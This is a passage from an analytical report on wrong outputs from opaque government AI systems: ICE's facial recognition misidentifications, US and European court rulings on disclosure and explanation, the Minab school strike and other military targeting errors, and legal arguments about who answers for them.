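During the arrests an officer photographed a woman known in court as M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which appears to describe the same searches, quotes a CBP official's testimony that both names were wrong. ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" answer about someone's immigration status and that agents should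 trust it over a birth certificate.

The testimony contradicts that claim. The officer's doubt was reasonable, and the second search should have strengthened it, since the two searches matched the same woman to two different people. Kasubhai wrote that only fingerprints would have given certainty. He also warned that the underlying data could be wrong and lead agents to people who were in the country lawfully.

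The case also shows why an error might get through even when agents can see that a match is uncertain. Another ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Kasubhai found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that ICE had made unlawful warrantless arrests, and he temporarily restricted the practice. The government appealed in April (Yoder, 2026, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*).

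### Other cases and the department's reply

Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a US citizen and Uber driver, was waiting for a fare at Minneapolis airport in January 2026 when about a dozen ICE agents asked for proof of his citizenship. His video shows an officer scanning him with a phone. He told Mother Jones that the app brought up a man called "Ali" (*A knock on the window and a glimpse of America’s surveillance future*, 2026). The agents scanned him again, failed to identify him and left. His account is the only source for the wrong name, and DHS declined to answer questions about it.

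A match can also help the person detained. Agents in Chicago detained Gutiérrez, a citizen who had no identification with him. According to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), they photographed his face with the app and soon admitted that he was telling the truth. Without the app, they might have held him longer.

DHS told Mother Jones that Mobile Fortify is a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification", but DHS hasn't published an error rate. Court filings show that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. If 1 per cent of those uses produced a wrong name, there would be about 1,000 errors. The number of press reports doesn't reliably indicate the true total, because many people never learn what name appeared on the agent's phone.

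### What appears on the screen

According to the privacy analysis, Mobile Fortify can show an agent a name, date of birth, immigration file number, family relationships, "possible" citizenship and "possible" visa overstay. Neither that description nor the inventory mentions a similarity score or a reason for the match. An agent could hardly use a list of template numbers anyway. It would be more useful to see the stored photograph beside the new one, with the date it was taken and a warning if the image is too poor for a reliable search.

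An address is easier to explain. ELITE could show whether it came from a warrant issued in 2016 or a medical record updated last month, and an officer would know which to trust. DHS says officers validate the source of the AI's outputs, which suggests they can see where an extracted address came from. In Oregon, however, an officer described an app that used several sources and gave only probabilities.

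### How a wrong match can spread

CBP stores every photograph and fingerprint from Mobile Fortify for 15 years, even if the app finds no match or the person is a citizen. Each record includes the location of the encounter and goes into the Automated Targeting System. People can't refuse the scan, and nobody has to tell them about it, so they have little chance to discover and correct a mistake.

If the stored record links Abdullahi's photograph to Ali's name, for example, a later search might find that photograph and return "Ali" again, which would seem to confirm the first, wrong match. No public document shows that this has happened.

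ICE's data about a person can already enter CBP's border screening, according to court records from Maine described in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). DHS also wants to merge its face and fingerprint databases into a single platform, according to Mother Jones. A single platform could make a correction easier to apply everywhere, but it could also spread an uncorrected error just as widely.

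The privacy officers concluded that Mobile Fortify needed a privacy impact assessment, the fuller review that should examine such risks. But according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), they decided that existing documents were enough. One of these, from 2019, covers biometric data only for people already known to ICE.

### Contesting a match

A wrongly matched person can offer better evidence, such as a passport, fingerprints or a relative who can identify them. They don't need to know how the network calculated the score, but someone has to be willing to look at the evidence. An agent who follows ICE's claim that the app outranks a birth certificate may refuse to look.

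In police work, a false match can take months to correct. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports that a woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as enough to arrest her without looking for other evidence.

She could at least go to court afterwards. If an army targets someone because of a wrong match, that person may not know about the match until the strike, when it is too late for any document to help.

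## Court rulings: what reasons a person flagged by an opaque system can obtain

A court can order a government to hand over records that a journalist or a relative could not otherwise see. How much people have learned this way varies with the country and the system's purpose. In the United States, two journalists who believed they were on a list of people to kill learned nothing about it in court. European courts have required much more disclosure, but in cases about air travel, policing and a phone contract.

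### Two journalists and the American kill list

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief whom SKYNET had scored as a likely courier, sued the US government in March 2017. His co-plaintiff in Zaidan v. Trump was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held Syria. Both believed officials had put them on a list of suspected terrorists whom American forces could kill, and they wanted their names removed or at least a chance to contest the decision.

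A federal court will hear a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In June 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that Zaidan lacked standing. She let him cite the leaked SKYNET document over the government's objection, and assumed for the ruling that the program had listed him. But he could not show that being on SKYNET's list led to placement on a kill list, and he had not named anyone on SKYNET's list whom American forces later attacked. He did not appeal.

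Kareem had no leaked score, but he described five near misses in the summer of 2016. Two strikes hit his news organisation's office, and another hit an area where he had just finished an interview. A missile destroyed a staff vehicle close to the one he was sitting in, and a later blast went off yards from his car. Collyer found this plausible enough to let three constitutional claims go ahead.

The two sides then spent two months trying to settle. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kareem v. Haspel*, the government offered to review a written submission from Kareem. He declined because he would have been answering evidence he had never seen, and he asked to see what the government already had. He wanted to know whether the United States had targeted him, on what facts and by what process, and whether it had tried to kill him in those five strikes.

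The government refused, invoking the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose disclosure could endanger national security. Its officials argued that a man who knew he was a target could evade attack, and that revealing what the government knew about him could expose its sources. In September 2019 Collyer accepted these arguments and dismissed the case because Kareem couldn't prove his claims without the information.

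The privilege is absolute, so a plaintiff's need for the evidence can't outweigh a valid claim by the government, even when his life is at stake. His need does affect how closely the judge examines the claim. Collyer read classified declarations from two senior officials. The rules didn't require her to examine the underlying evidence, and her opinion doesn't mention her doing so.

Kareem suggested using a procedure from criminal trials that lets the government replace a secret document with a summary if the summary leaves the defendant about as able to defend himself. Collyer replied that the procedure protects people the government has chosen to prosecute, and Kareem was suing. He would therefore have had a right to more of the evidence if the government had charged him with terrorism than if it had secretly decided to kill him.

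In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), the D.C. Circuit threw out Collyer's ruling and ordered her to dismiss the case for lack of standing instead. The judges found nothing that plausibly tied any of the strikes to the United States or showed that Kareem was the target. Syrian and Russian forces were bombing the same region, and other people had been with him each time. His lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain the missile was a Hellfire, the type he associated with American drones. The judges reasoned that if these allegations were enough, anyone with a phone and some contact with militants could sue after a few explosions in a war zone.

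That is a fair concern, and Kareem's evidence was thin. But the rule is circular for anyone a government targets in secret, because he must plausibly show that it targeted him before he can ask for the records that would prove it. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case and gave no reason, according to the legal charity Reprieve.

No court established whether either man was on a list, which data or software might have put him there, or whether anyone had checked. The appeals court also didn't decide whether the state secrets privilege can defeat a citizen's claim to a hearing before his government kills him. The two cases are good evidence of how little the United States would disclose, but they don't show whether its targeting was accurate.

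### Air passengers in the EU

An EU law on passenger name records requires airlines to give a special unit in each country booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The data include contact details, means of payment and baggage. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. An official must review each hit before passing it on.

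A Belgian human rights group argued that this violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the law, but only on a narrow reading. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

The judgment includes the kind of error figure that armies don't publish. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the software had been wrong about at least five out of six people it identified. The figure comes from counting the hits that reviewers rejected, so it leaves out any wrong hits they accepted. The court didn't think so many errors made the system unsuitable, but said its suitability essentially depended on the human review working properly.

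The court also barred self-learning systems from changing the screening criteria without human intervention or review. Its first reason was that the law requires "pre-determined" criteria. It added that because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. An official couldn't properly review such a hit, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy.

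The scope of this ban is unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that it allows machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. Read literally, the ban covers only systems that keep changing by themselves, so it might allow a random forest like SKYNET's, which engineers train once and then leave unchanged. But the court's concern about opacity applies just as much to a large model that has stopped learning.

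A flagged passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the passenger does sue, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. That exception doesn't limit what the judge can see, so even in a security case someone outside the agency could check why the software flagged a person, a check that Kareem never got.

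### Police databases in Germany

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham platform, which its police ran as hessenDATA. The platform had automated access to three police databases and also used phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and messages between police stations. Hesse argued that separate systems hid important connections, as they had during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU.

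GFF, a German civil liberties group, and several partners challenged the Hesse law. Other complainants challenged a similar Hamburg law, which police had not yet used. Germany's constitution protects people's control over how others use their data. The question was whether police could analyse stored data to prevent crime before identifying a specific danger.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) allowed automated analysis in principle but found both provisions unconstitutional because their conditions for using it were too loose. Hesse used its platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and about 12,000 of them relied on the provision found unconstitutional. The court let Hesse keep using that provision until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under strict limits, including a requirement that police confirm in writing each time that the data were suitable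 for preventing the expected crime.

The judges counted opacity, the amount of data and the error rate among the factors that make an analysis more intrusive. They reasoned that legal protection and official oversight are impossible if nobody can find and correct errors. Police may therefore use self-learning systems only with special safeguards. A legislature that wants to permit analysis before there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty must rule these systems out.

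The court also recognised that even ordinary software with fixed rules can be complex and "largely beyond scrutiny for users and affected persons alike". That could well describe a platform that follows links through several databases, even if each rule makes sense on its own.

The ruling also requires police to label or separate information from especially intrusive surveillance before any preventive analysis. The requirement is meant to protect privacy, but the labels would also help an investigator trace a wrong output.

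However, the court didn't examine whether Hesse's safeguards were good enough, because the complainants had not argued those points in enough detail. Its remarks on AI and oversight are therefore general standards and don't establish that anyone had tested hessenDATA for errors.

### When the rule is clear and the record is wrong

Suppose a program flags any passenger whose name and date of birth match those of a wanted person. If the police drop the case but forget to delete the record, the program will flag an innocent passenger. The CJEU's objection to opaque AI won't help him, because anyone can understand the program's rule.

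Other parts of the judgment might. The court recognised that the passenger data were unverified and that this caused errors. It ruled that the units may compare these data only with databases of people or objects the authorities are looking for, and that officials must have objective grounds for adding someone to such a database. It also required the individual review of each hit, whatever method produced it.

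An older case, Commission v Spain (2006), goes further. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the CJEU, cited it in a speech on automated decision-making. Spain had turned away two Algerians married to EU citizens because they were on a shared European list of people to refuse entry. The court ruled that Spain should first have checked whether the men were a genuine threat, even though everyone knew why the system had flagged them.

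European law covers bad data through the duty to check rather than the ban on self-learning systems. The reviewer has to check the record against another source. A reviewer who compares the passenger's passport with the wanted person's photograph should notice if they are different men with the same name. If the record is about the right man but out of date, the photograph will match, and the reviewer will catch the error only by asking the authority that made the entry whether it still wants him.

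### Reasons for a refused phone contract

The most detailed ruling on explanations comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in a case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that an Austrian woman known as CK couldn't get the contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the CJEU had to decide what that phrase means.

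In February 2025 the court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither would be easy for her to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

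A counterfactual explanation of this kind can expose a wrong record. For example, if CK learned that she would have passed with a different address, she could check which address the company had for her.

This right has two gaps that matter for fused-data targeting systems. The GDPR doesn't apply to police investigations, which have their own EU rules, or to national security. The right also applies mainly to decisions that a computer makes alone. According to a Mondaq article on an earlier CJEU ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person at the bank really decides on the loan. The person has to think about the decision, so a token approval doesn't count. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name might fail that test, but proving it would require records of how he worked.

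### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act partly fills the second gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an authority or company bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and that decision significantly harms them, even if a human made the final decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Many uses in policing, migration and biometric identification count as high-risk, but other EU or national laws can restrict the right.

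An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others. Those duties include keeping logs, so people who ask for an explanation before the duties apply may find that nobody kept the records needed to give a good one.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A European army could therefore use a targeting platform without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to follow the law of armed conflict. A police force using similar software to find suspects could owe one. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules people have written, so the simple name-matching program is probably excluded too.

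### Comparing the remedies

Judges can also ask whether the person who used the software had good enough grounds to act, without examining how the software works. In the Oregon immigration case, the legal question was whether the arrests were lawful, so nobody had to explain how Mobile Fortify calculated a match. But the officers had to testify, and their testimony made public that the app had returned two conflicting matches for one woman. Cross-examining an operator can reveal why nobody acted on an obvious warning, which analyzing the face-matching network would not show.

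The other rulings offer four kinds of response, which differ in how much they could reveal about a wrong output.

| Response | Which data were wrong? | What did the computation do? | Why did nobody catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the opaque method | Not answered | Easier to find out, if the replacement is readable | Not answered |
| Require reasons | Often, if the reasons list the data | In outline | Rarely |
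| Require independent review | Yes, if the records survive | Partly | Yes, if the reviewer can question staff |
| Refuse to hear the case | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |

A ban protects people who never learn that a system flagged them, but it may rule out the most accurate software available, especially for images.

A right to reasons doesn't help people who don't know that police have analysed their data. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that people seldom find out, so courts rarely get the chance to correct the rules. It therefore wanted authorities to publish their criteria and document how they apply them, so that data protection officers could check their work.

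For secret targeting, independent review is the most promising of the four, because a judge or inspector with the right clearance can do it without warning the target. The review has to cover the data as well as the software. After the German ruling, Euro Security (2023) reported that Bavaria's interior minister would tell the state parliament what a Fraunhofer research institute had found in the source code of the state's new police search platform. A source code review might find a hidden function or a programming mistake, but it would miss a wrong entry in a police file, because the code doesn't contain the police records.

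Secret review also has a drawback, because it excludes the person who knows most about the facts. A judge who reads that a suspect's phone was at a militant's house may have no reason to question this evidence, while the suspect could tell her that he had given the phone to his brother.

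## Legal and ethical argument: who answers when nobody fully understands the system

In war, who should answer for harm depends on what people had a duty to do and what they knew when they failed to do it, so finding out why a system was wrong doesn't settle the question.

### Duties before and after an attack

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout the operation. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, explains that these rules also bind countries as customary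 law.

What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The strike on the school in Minab killed more than 150 people after officers reportedly relied on a database entry that still listed the building as part of a naval base. The building had been a school for about a decade, and unclassified satellite images showed the change. Just Security finds this hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible. It also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the two that followed, because the duty of constant care continues after a commander approves a strike.

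US doctrine requires targeting officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources, so they can't accept a label from an old database without checking it. A military lawyer also reviews each target, but a lawyer who sees only the old label can't tell that it is wrong.

After an attack, governments must investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. Opacity can also undermine this duty. When the US military investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, it couldn't say whether the strike that killed him was one of those in which analysts had used AI.

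### Negligence, recklessness and intent

Suppose an officer approves a strike on the bread truck from the earlier examples. If she should have checked the date of the map that marks the warehouse as a depot but didn't, she is negligent. If she sees that the map is ten years old, realises the truck may well be civilian and approves the strike anyway, she is reckless. If she knows it is a bread truck, she is intentionally attacking a civilian object.

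The difference matters because an attack can violate the law of armed conflict without being a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Just Security argues that even gross negligence doesn't meet this standard, so an honest mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of it. Whether recklessness is enough is more contested. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, that recklessness could make an attack on civilians wilful.

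A system with a known error rate is hard to fit into these categories. If an officer knows that about 10 per cent of the names on a list like Lavender's are wrong and approves 100 of them unchecked, the chance that all 100 are right is about 1 in 38,000. He can be almost certain that he is approving some civilians as targets, yet he believes each name is probably correct. That looks more like recklessness than intent. Since all targeting carries some risk of error, the case against him depends mainly on whether he skipped an easy check, such as finding out who was using the phone.

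Commanders can also answer for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he should have known of the crime. Just Security says that the commander must have known of it or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Under either test, the subordinate must have committed a crime, and an honest mistake usually isn't one.

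For Minab, Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty to check or update the record, knew or should have known about that duty, and failed to carry it out. Negligence would be enough. But the offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst or contractor who made the same mistake could not be charged with it.

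### Verifying a target without understanding the software

Article 57 is about the target, however the commander came to suspect it. If she can't learn why a detector labelled a truck a missile carrier, she may still be able to send a drone for a closer look. If the new pictures clearly show a launcher, she has verified the target without understanding the detector. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat but someone reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon.

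Other outputs are much harder to check in this way. Nobody can look at a man and tell whether he deserves a rating of 83 out of 100 for membership of an armed group. The commander would need to see the reports behind the rating or find other evidence. The ICRC says that relying only on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. A second system wouldn't help if it used the same database. Just Security warns that software could have given an old mistake like the one at Minab a false air of analytical confidence.

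A commander might reply that she had no time to check. That is a good defence if an enemy missile is about to launch, but a much weaker one if her own army chose to process a thousand targets an hour, because an army shouldn't be able to excuse itself from checking by leaving no time for it.

The United States also regards an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably believed, in good faith, that the target was lawful. Whether it is reasonable to believe a system's output should depend on the system's record in similar conditions. For example, a score of 99 per cent is a weak basis for a winter strike if nobody has tested the detector in snow.

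### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
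2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. When that behaviour kills someone, neither the makers nor the users are responsible.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, because it makes no sense to punish it.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Sparrow adds that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, and concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

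The argument only partly fits fused-data targeting systems, because a person approves each target. An analyst who can reject a target has some control, but she may not know enough to tell when to reject one.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use a system they can't check. They can predict that it will make mistakes, even if they may not be able to predict a particular one. Wood and Rebera say that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system, and that nobody should use one without a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. In their view, giving a task to software can shift responsibility from one person to another but never removes it.

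This reply works well against an army that uses an untested system or tolerates a high error rate that it could reduce, but less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose an army adopts a detector after finding that it makes half as many mistakes as the army's analysts. The army also requires a second source for every target, but both sources are wrong about the bread truck. The army was not culpable for choosing the detector, since relying on its analysts would probably have killed more civilians. There may be nobody to blame for the driver's death, just as there may be nobody to blame when careful people make a mistake without software.

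A government can still owe the driver's family an explanation and compensation. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof writes that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians in war. She proposes ways to compensate these civilians, which would also give armies a reason to prevent accidents.

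Crootof points out that a state is legally responsible only if it has done something internationally wrongful, which leaves a loophole for accidents. That loophole may not cover Minab because, according to Just Security's analysis, failing to take all reasonable steps to verify the target would itself violate the law, even if nobody intended to hit a school.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many people are involved. An official buys the system, a general decides to use it, an engineer sets the threshold and a commander sets the pace. Each can say they relied on the others. Explaining the neural network wouldn't solve this, but a record of who made each decision would help.

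Many of the wrong outputs with known causes came from mistakes that somebody could have discovered. At Minab the record was old, and in Gaza phones had passed to new owners. But these cases may not be typical, because investigators are more likely to find an old record than a fault inside a neural network.

### Blame and the nearest operator

Even when many people contributed to an error, the blame may fall on one of them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

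An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each name is at risk of this. His approval is on file, but there may be no record of the decision to give him only 20 seconds. Prosecutions for dereliction of duty could have a similar effect, because they require a failure by a specific person. It may be easier to convict the officer who copied a wrong entry than the officials who never arranged for anyone to review the database. Just Security sees a systemic failure in the legal review's inability to catch the old label at Minab, and Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets.

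Operators can still deserve blame. An analyst failed to do her job if she had a recent image, enough time and the authority to say no, but clicked "accept" without looking. To judge her fairly, an investigator needs to know what she could see and what would have happened if she had refused.

### Does a commander need to understand the system?

Sullivan makes the legal case for explainability in a Lieber Institute article. The law requires commanders to use reasonable judgement in telling lawful targets from civilians, which is especially difficult when a civilian may have taken a direct part in the fighting. A US naval handbook says that international law doesn't define direct participation, so combatants must make an honest determination from the available facts. Sullivan argues that a commander can't easily do this if she doesn't know what the system's output is based on.

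Sullivan sees a bigger problem in weighing civilian harm against military advantage than in verifying targets. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on the campaign plan, and Germany has said that military advantage can't be calculated in the abstract. If software weighs harm against advantage and gives only a recommendation, the commander can't tell how much value it placed on either. This argument seems right, and it is a good reason to leave the weighing to people. His argument about verifying targets is less conclusive, because a commander may have other evidence.

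Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust doesn't require transparency. People trust colleagues without seeing into their minds, and soldiers trust dogs. A handler may not know exactly why a dog behaves as it does, but learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants people who work with opaque military systems to become handlers. They would take part in training the system, try to trick it, see how engineers correct its mistakes, and help investigate failures. A handler would have to halt a strike that was too dangerous for civilians, and would answer for what the system did.

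Wood and Rebera add that judgement is a limited resource, which tiredness and overload use up. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might make worse decisions if she tried to handle everything herself. They think she should consider an opaque system if working without it would exhaust her judgement and neither colleagues nor more predictable software could take on enough of the work. She could limit the risk by using it only in a certain area, or only against incoming missiles.

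The comparison with dogs has weaknesses. Wood acknowledges that a network can spread one fault to many machines at once, whereas a badly trained dog is a local problem. A handler also sees immediately when a dog bites the wrong person, but an analyst may never learn whether a truck was carrying missiles. Without that feedback, familiarity could make her more confident but no more accurate.

Maven can also change faster than a dog does, because its developers have worked in 90-day cycles. Someone who has learned how a detector fails in snow may know nothing about how the platform links phone records. An army could train only a small share of more than 100,000 users as closely as Wood suggests.

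Handlers' intuition might still be valuable. An army could test it by asking handlers to predict which new images a detector will misread, then comparing their predictions with those of people who have never used the detector.

The two sides disagree less than they seem. Sullivan thinks nobody can follow all of a large network's calculations, and Wood and Rebera require at least a minimal understanding. A commander needs to know where the data came from and how old they are, and she can't learn this from being familiar with a detector. She could probably judge the computation better from its error rate in similar conditions than from an explanation, because explanations have done poorly in tests. She must also be able to reject the output, which the ICRC considers necessary to keep her approval from becoming a formality.

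### Justifying the whole system in public

People who can't follow a detector's calculations can still judge the choices officials made when they set it up. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* proposes that governments justify the whole decision system instead of explaining individual outputs. Governments would have to defend the system's purpose, data, training and effects on different groups, and citizens could then hold them to account.

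One of her examples, which involves no machine learning, is the algorithm the British government used during the pandemic to predict grades for students whose A-level exams it had cancelled. Almost 40 per cent received lower grades than they expected, with the largest reductions for good students at large state schools. A counterfactual explanation might have shown one student that ranking higher at her school would have raised her grade, but it wouldn't have revealed this pattern. Once the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, the public could see which choices had caused the problem. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

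Publishing technical information doesn't always have this effect. Pamuk describes a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of possible child abuse. The county released much of its data and methodology, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool discriminates. She argues that officials have not publicly defended their goals and compromises to the families most affected.

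A government could justify a targeting system without naming any targets. It could state how it defines a member of an armed group, what error rate it accepts and what checks it requires. If Israel had published the definition behind Lavender's training data, outsiders could have asked whether it included civil defence workers.

But Pamuk's proposal depends on citizens who can punish their government, and the people most at risk from a targeting system usually live in another country. Voters might even approve of a system that protects their own soldiers by endangering foreign civilians. A general justification wouldn't explain to a family in Minab why a missile hit their daughter's school, so governments would still need to investigate individual cases.

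Institutions may say that secrecy prevents them from justifying a system publicly. Cofone argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that institutions often treat a decision to withhold information as if it were a technical limit. He recommends different levels of disclosure for different audiences. The public could see overall results and error rates, while auditors could examine code under confidentiality agreements.

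His main example is nH Predict, a program that predicted how long elderly American patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of coverage won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The company could have published both figures without revealing any code. The patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so their success rate isn't the program's overall error rate, but it should have prompted an investigation.

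Cofone accepts that people can sometimes exploit disclosure, especially if they can easily change what the system measures. Camouflage is one such change, so armies have a better reason than insurers to hide how a detector fails. They have much less reason to hide how often reviewers reject the detector's suggestions.

### Dividing the duties

No single person can prevent all of these errors. A reasonable division of responsibility would give each party duties that match what it can know and change.

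| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Data owner | Date and review records, correct mistakes, and tell everyone who received the old version |
| Vendor | Test the system in realistic conditions, report known faults, and keep old versions |
| Operator | Compare outputs with an independent source, record doubts, and stop if the check fails |
| Commander | Decide whether to use the system, set its limits and pace, and make sure someone verifies targets |
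| State | Pay for checks, investigate errors, publish findings, and compensate victims |

Some of these duties should overlap. The Defense Intelligence Agency was reportedly responsible for the label on the Minab school, but Just Security stresses that targeting officers, lawyers and the commander shared the duty to verify it. The ICRC says that people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks can't transfer their legal responsibility to software.

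The vendor's duties may be the hardest to enforce. Crootof writes that US military contractors don't have to pay product-liability claims, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. A contractor that wants more work has reason to make reliable products, but also to exaggerate what they can do.

Buyers can deal with part of this problem in the contract. Cofone suggests asking what the system optimises, how the vendor assembled the training data, and how often the system makes mistakes for different groups. If a vendor says its error rates are secret, the buyer should ask what harm revealing them would do. For classified systems, the contract should also specify who will report failures to the vendor, because the vendor may be unable to see them.

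### What each measure would expose

The proposed safeguards would catch different errors.

| Measure | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and dated records | Old entries and repeated reports | A recent entry that was always wrong |
| Frozen versions and replayable logs | False links, changed thresholds and the effects of updates | Why a network misread an image |
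| Automated checks for disqualifying evidence | Schools and hospitals that appear in other sources | Unlisted civilian sites and mistaken identities |
| A right to refuse | Doubts that operators already have | Errors that look convincing |
| Independent investigation | Ignored warnings and pressure from superiors | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Mandatory publication | Patterns across many cases | Causes, if it covers only totals |

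An automated check might have prevented the Minab strike, since unclassified satellite images showed that the building was no longer part of the naval base. Software could compare every proposed target with school websites, public maps and recent satellite images. If it had flagged 2 per cent of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the war with Iran, analysts would have had 260 places to examine. At an hour per place, seven people could have examined them all in a week.

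Such a check can be useful even if nobody fully understands the software, because a person can investigate each alarm and loses only an hour if it is false. But the check has to use sources other than the target database, or it may repeat the database's mistakes. Operators must also understand that the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that a building is military.

Replayable logs could protect operators as well as help investigators. If a log shows that the analyst's screen didn't display the date of an entry, it is harder to blame her for missing it. Logs would also show whether the right to refuse has any effect in practice. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and an operator approves all of its first 1,000 suggestions, she has probably accepted about 100 errors. Her superiors should then find out whether she has enough time, and whether refusing would harm her career.

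Minab shows why an investigation should be independent. A preliminary military inquiry reportedly found that US forces were probably responsible. But President Trump had first blamed Iran, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that he was still saying in June, "I don't think it was us." Military investigators may find it hard to contradict their commander-in-chief. The UN human rights chief and several UN experts have called for an independent investigation.

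### Policies and bills in late 2026

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires personnel to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force and to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. It describes this understanding only in general terms, and Wood notes that it doesn't explain how personnel should acquire it. Because the directive is about weapon systems, it may not cover a platform that only recommends targets.

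The Pentagon also had a programme to reduce the errors themselves. Its 2022 action plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI for that purpose, and the department hired about 166 people to work on the problem. Crootof says that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the department scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. She cites research showing that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so cutting this work could lead to more civilian harm. US Central Command says it is still trying to reduce civilian harm, and it held a symposium on the subject in October 2026.

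International commitments are mostly voluntary. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023, isn't legally binding. It calls for data sources, methods and documentation that auditors can examine. In a Lieber Institute article, Sullivan criticises it for not mentioning explainability and says that NATO's revised AI strategy set no specific goals for explainability either. However, auditing the data would do more to expose an old map or a wrong phone record than explaining the detector would.

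Diplomats at the UN have discussed "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons since 2014. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as combining understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility, and notes that countries haven't agreed on a definition or made it part of international humanitarian law. In its recommendations, which are also not binding, the ICRC says users should be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs, and armies should be especially cautious with systems that predict events or recommend actions.

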